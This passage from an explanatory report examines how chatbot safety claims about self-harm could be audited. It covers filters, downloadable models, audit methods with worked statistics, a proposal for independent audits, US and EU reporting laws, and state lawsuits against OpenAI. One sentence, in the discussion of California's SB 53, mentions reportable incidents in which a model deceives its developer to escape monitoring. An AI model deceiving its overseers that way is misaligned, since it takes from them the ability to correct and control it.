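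Better evidence usually requires more personal information. A filter can work with one exchange, but a safety note keeps a record of someone's worst moments, and age prediction uses what a person talks about and when. Companies have limited some of these intrusions. For example, parents who link an account can't read their teenager's conversations. But these limits also mean that a parent who receives a vague alert may not know how urgently to act.

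Privacy also affects whether safeguards work. Someone who expects a stranger to read their conversations may avoid mentioning suicide, open a second account or use a different chatbot.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost every safeguard described here runs on a company's computers. When someone downloads a model's weights and runs it at home, the developer has no account to ban and can't estimate the user's age or monitor their use. The user can also leave out any filter the developer supplies.

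External safeguards can still help businesses that build products on such models. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of small add-ons that leave the original model unchanged. One add-on classifies each response as harmless or as one of six types of harm, such as social bias or violence. If the response is harmful, a second add-on trained for that type of harm rewrites it. A business can add or remove types without retraining the whole model, so the same framework can suit a children's service or a medical one.

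The sorting step scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Another AI model supplied the labels counted as correct, so the score shows agreement with that model and not necessarily with people. Checking whether the rewritten answers were safe needs a separate test. At best, the add-ons protect the customers of a business that installs them.

The developer of a downloadable model has to rely on training and the choice of training data to stop someone who wants harmful help. In the layer calculation, this makes the filter's miss rate 100%, so the overall failure rate equals the model's own. A company that releases its weights therefore can't support a safety claim about the released model with results from its hosted product, where filters and monitoring were running.

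## Audits and legal duties to report

Companies hold most of the evidence needed to check their safety figures, including the conversations, the grader's instructions and the records of who acted on an alert. Outside testers can't see any of this, but an auditor could if the company agreed or a law required it. So far, the main reporting laws require companies to describe their procedures and disclose serious incidents. State attorneys general have also started to challenge safety claims in court.

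### Documents, models and live systems

In a document audit, the auditor compares a company's public statements with its internal policies, test reports and records of decisions. This can establish that a test took place, when it happened and who approved the launch, but not that users got better answers.

In a model audit, the auditor tests the model directly, preferably with filters off as well as on. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, did this for biology and found a weakness that OpenAI then fixed. Such testing shows how a model responds to the auditor's prompts, but not how often users run into the same failure.

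In an audit of a live system, auditors sample real conversations and trace how the whole product, including its filters, routing and alerts, handled them. This is the most intrusive kind of audit and the only one that can directly confirm that undesired responses have fallen in production traffic.

### Auditing a claimed 65% fall

To check OpenAI's claimed 65% fall in undesired responses about self-harm and suicide, an auditor would first write down which responses count as undesired, which conversations they come from, and which dates and model versions the claim covers. Before looking at any data, the auditor would also decide what result would confirm the claim.

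The auditor next checks the sampling rules, because a company can lower its rate without improving the chatbot's answers. Suppose a detector selects 1,000 risky conversations and 200 contain an undesired response, a rate of 20%. The company then makes the detector more sensitive, so that it also selects 1,000 milder conversations, 20 of which contain an undesired response. The rate drops to 11%, a fall of 45%, although the chatbot behaves as before. The auditor needs to confirm that the same detector, with the same settings, selected the conversations in both periods. The auditor should also list the kinds of conversations that could never enter the sample, such as temporary chats.

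The auditor then draws a fresh sample. To protect users, the company can run the auditor's sampling code on its own machines, remove identifying details and let a few clinicians read the conversations on site under a confidentiality agreement. If the rate really fell by 65%, from 20% to 7%, a sample of 1,000 risky conversations from each period would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 73% for the fall. If it fell by the same proportion from 2% to 0.7%, the interval would be about 18% to 85%, and the auditor would need roughly ten times as many conversations for the same precision. If the company has deleted its older conversations, the auditor can only replay the old model on newer ones, which is a weaker test.

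Clinicians label the sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. The auditor uses their labels to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model. Suppose the grader detects 90% of the old model's undesired responses but only 60% of the new model's, because the new model's failures are subtler. Leaving false alarms aside, if the measured rate fell from 20% to 7%, the true rate would have fallen from about 22% to 12%, a reduction of slightly less than half.

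A forecast makes the next claim easier to audit. Without a forecast, an auditor can't rule out that the company calculated several measures and published the most flattering one. Before a launch, the company gives the auditor its predicted rates, sampling code and grader instructions, and the auditor later checks that none of them changed before the results came in. OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. To separate the effect of training from that of new safeguards, the auditor would also ask the company to replay the old and new models with and without those safeguards.

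The last set of records covers what happened after the system raised a flag. For a random sample of flags, the auditor checks when the system raised each one, when a person reviewed it, what that person decided and when any message reached a parent or other contact. If staff reviewed 300 of 400 flags within an hour, 60 later and 40 never, a more accurate classifier would not help with those 40. The auditor also needs a sample of accounts with no flags, because a crisis that the system missed won't appear in the flag records.

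An audit like this could confirm that the model's responses had improved, but not that fewer people were injured as a result. Its conclusions could also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.1 came out about a month after the October update, so an audit that took two months would have described a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

### Proposals and completed reviews

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for independent audits, in which outside experts would verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, including training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. The proposal covers harms such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm, so it would apply to a claim like OpenAI's. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute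 (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched publicly in January 2026.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and can mainly judge one system. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones, and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

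The proposal calls level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments at the time used only public information and products. When companies gave more access, they usually did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. The companies could also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Two outside reviews from 2026 show how much access can vary. SecureBio could test an unreleased model with its filters off, whereas OpenAI set narrow terms for the review of the Hugging Face breach. Neither review tested a claim about people in distress.

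Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers came closer to an audit of live conversations. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so an auditor working the same way would have to trust Anthropic's software to analyze them correctly. The auditor could check a small set of conversations from users who consented, which would address part of that problem.

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) calls them the first of their kind in the United States. One of them, Senate Bill 813, sets up a framework for independent audits, according to Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Common standards would make it harder for a company to present a narrow test as a full audit.

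### What companies must report by law

California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), deals most directly with self-harm. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, the law may also cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

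From July 1, 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that states how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

A count of referrals measures a company's activity rather than harm. Suppose one company refers 9,000 of 10,000 people in crisis and another refers 10,000 of 40,000. The second company would report more referrals even though it missed three-quarters of the people who needed one. The law limits the report to the listed information, so a company that wanted to give the number of people in crisis would have to publish it elsewhere.

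An earlier version of the bill required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A legislative analysis of a later version lists the number of referrals instead of the number of detections, and the final law doesn't require audits. Reporting both numbers would have let readers estimate the share of detected cases that led to a referral. CalMatters (2025) reports that child-safety groups turned against the bill after late changes, while a technology industry group came to support it.

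The law also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Those cases could reveal more about harm than the annual reports.

California's other main law covers developers of the most computationally intensive models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. More than 50 suicides linked to a chatbot would not meet this definition if they were separate incidents.

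Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include catastrophic harm, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public won't see the individual reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

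The law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. A false claim that a chatbot gives fewer bad answers about self-harm would generally fall outside this ban and be left to ordinary consumer law.

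New York has two comparable laws. Its companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but it does not require them to report the results. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

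The EU AI Act covers harm to individuals more directly. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers ten days to report a death after learning that their model was involved. The duty therefore depends on the developer finding out about the death and recognising its model's involvement.

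| Law | Who reports | What, and to whom | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and protocols, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from July 1, 2027 | Procedure |
| California SB 53 (incidents) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if the danger is imminent | Severe incidents, case by case |
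| California SB 53 (internal use) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Estimated risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Safety incidents, to the state | Within 72 hours | Severe incidents, case by case |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; ten days for a death under the code | Harm to individuals, case by case |

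None of these duties requires a company to report how often its chatbot gives undesired responses in risky conversations. A company could claim a 65% fall in such responses and comply with every duty without publishing the figures behind the claim.

### Oregon's lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI under its consumer protection law, the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. In *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice accuses the company of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety. The state wants at least $2.035 billion in damages, civil penalties and a court order requiring stronger safeguards. No specific incident in Oregon prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

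Several of the allegations concern features that an auditor could test. Nair (2026), in *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety*, reports that the state objects to alerts that work only if a parent chooses to link an account. Oregon also alleges that until August 2026, OpenAI did not verify at sign-up that teenagers had the parental consent its own policies required. The state's main evidence about ChatGPT for Teens is the Common Sense Media testing described earlier, including its finding of missing alerts to parents.

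OpenAI calls its protections for young people "industry-leading" and says that many other AI products lack them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company responded similarly to earlier state lawsuits, adding that "no system can be perfect". Nair reports that OpenAI explained the missing alerts by saying that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that a technical problem may also have delayed them. No court has ruled on Oregon's claims.

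OpenAI's internal logs could settle much of the dispute over alerts. If testers sent their messages before the accounts had finished linking, the test is weak evidence about alerts on established accounts. If linking was complete, the company's explanation would depend on the technical problem. Either way, parents would have reason to complain if nobody had told them about the delay.

Oregon's case focuses on what OpenAI told parents, so the court may be able to decide whether those statements were misleading without deciding whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. The damages are harder to justify. Nair reports that the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said his office based the amount on how many children in Oregon use or have access to ChatGPT. That number measures exposure, and many of those children may not have been harmed.

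Other states have made similar claims. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Eight more states sued separately in October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks. States can also demand records before they sue. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) sought information from OpenAI for an investigation into deceptive practices.

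Lawsuits like these could discourage vague reassurance, but they could also discourage companies from publishing numbers. A company worried about being sued might prefer a claim like "industry-leading", which is hard to disprove, to a claim that undesired responses fell by 65%, which anyone with the right records can check. Requiring every company to publish the same audited figures would remove the option of making only the vague claim.

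### Whether outside audits should be mandatory

The main argument for mandatory audits is that publishing more information isn't enough, because some of the evidence is rightly confidential and a company that checks its own claims has an interest in a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial statements and food supply chains receive more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. If audits stay voluntary, the companies with the worst results can decline them.

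Cost is a reasonable objection, but a weaker one for large companies. If three clinicians each spent five minutes on each of 2,000 conversations, the review would take 500 hours and cost $100,000 at $200 an hour. If failures were rare enough to require 20,000 conversations, it would cost $1 million, plus secure access and analysis. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the larger number of conversations would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue in clinicians' work. A small company might struggle to pay, which is a reason to base the requirement on revenue or number of users.

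Privacy is harder to resolve. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has not necessarily agreed to let an auditor read the conversation. Removing names helps, but the story may still identify the person. An auditor could use only conversations from people who consent, but those people may differ from the ones who don't. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies compare public collections of consented conversations with their private data, to show outsiders how far to trust the public collections. For rare crises, a few trained people probably still have to read some real conversations. Clear notice to users and strict limits on what auditors may keep would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

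Another objection is that audits might certify very little. An auditor who applies the company's own definition of a good answer can confirm the percentage even if the definition is poor. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want auditors to be free to choose their own measures, supervised by an independent body, which they compare to the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

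Mandatory audits could start by checking sample sizes, the grader's consistency and the time it took to act on an alert. These checks wouldn't produce agreement about what a good answer is, because even clinicians often disagree, but they don't require it.

The last objection is that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

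Complete financial independence may be difficult in such a small field. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Common Sense Media, which OpenAI helps to fund, joined the company in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots in 2026, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Common Sense Media still judged ChatGPT for Teens harshly, which suggests that such ties don't guarantee a favourable result. Control over the audit may matter more than the source of the money, because an auditor is harder to influence if they can choose the sample and publish the findings without the company's approval.
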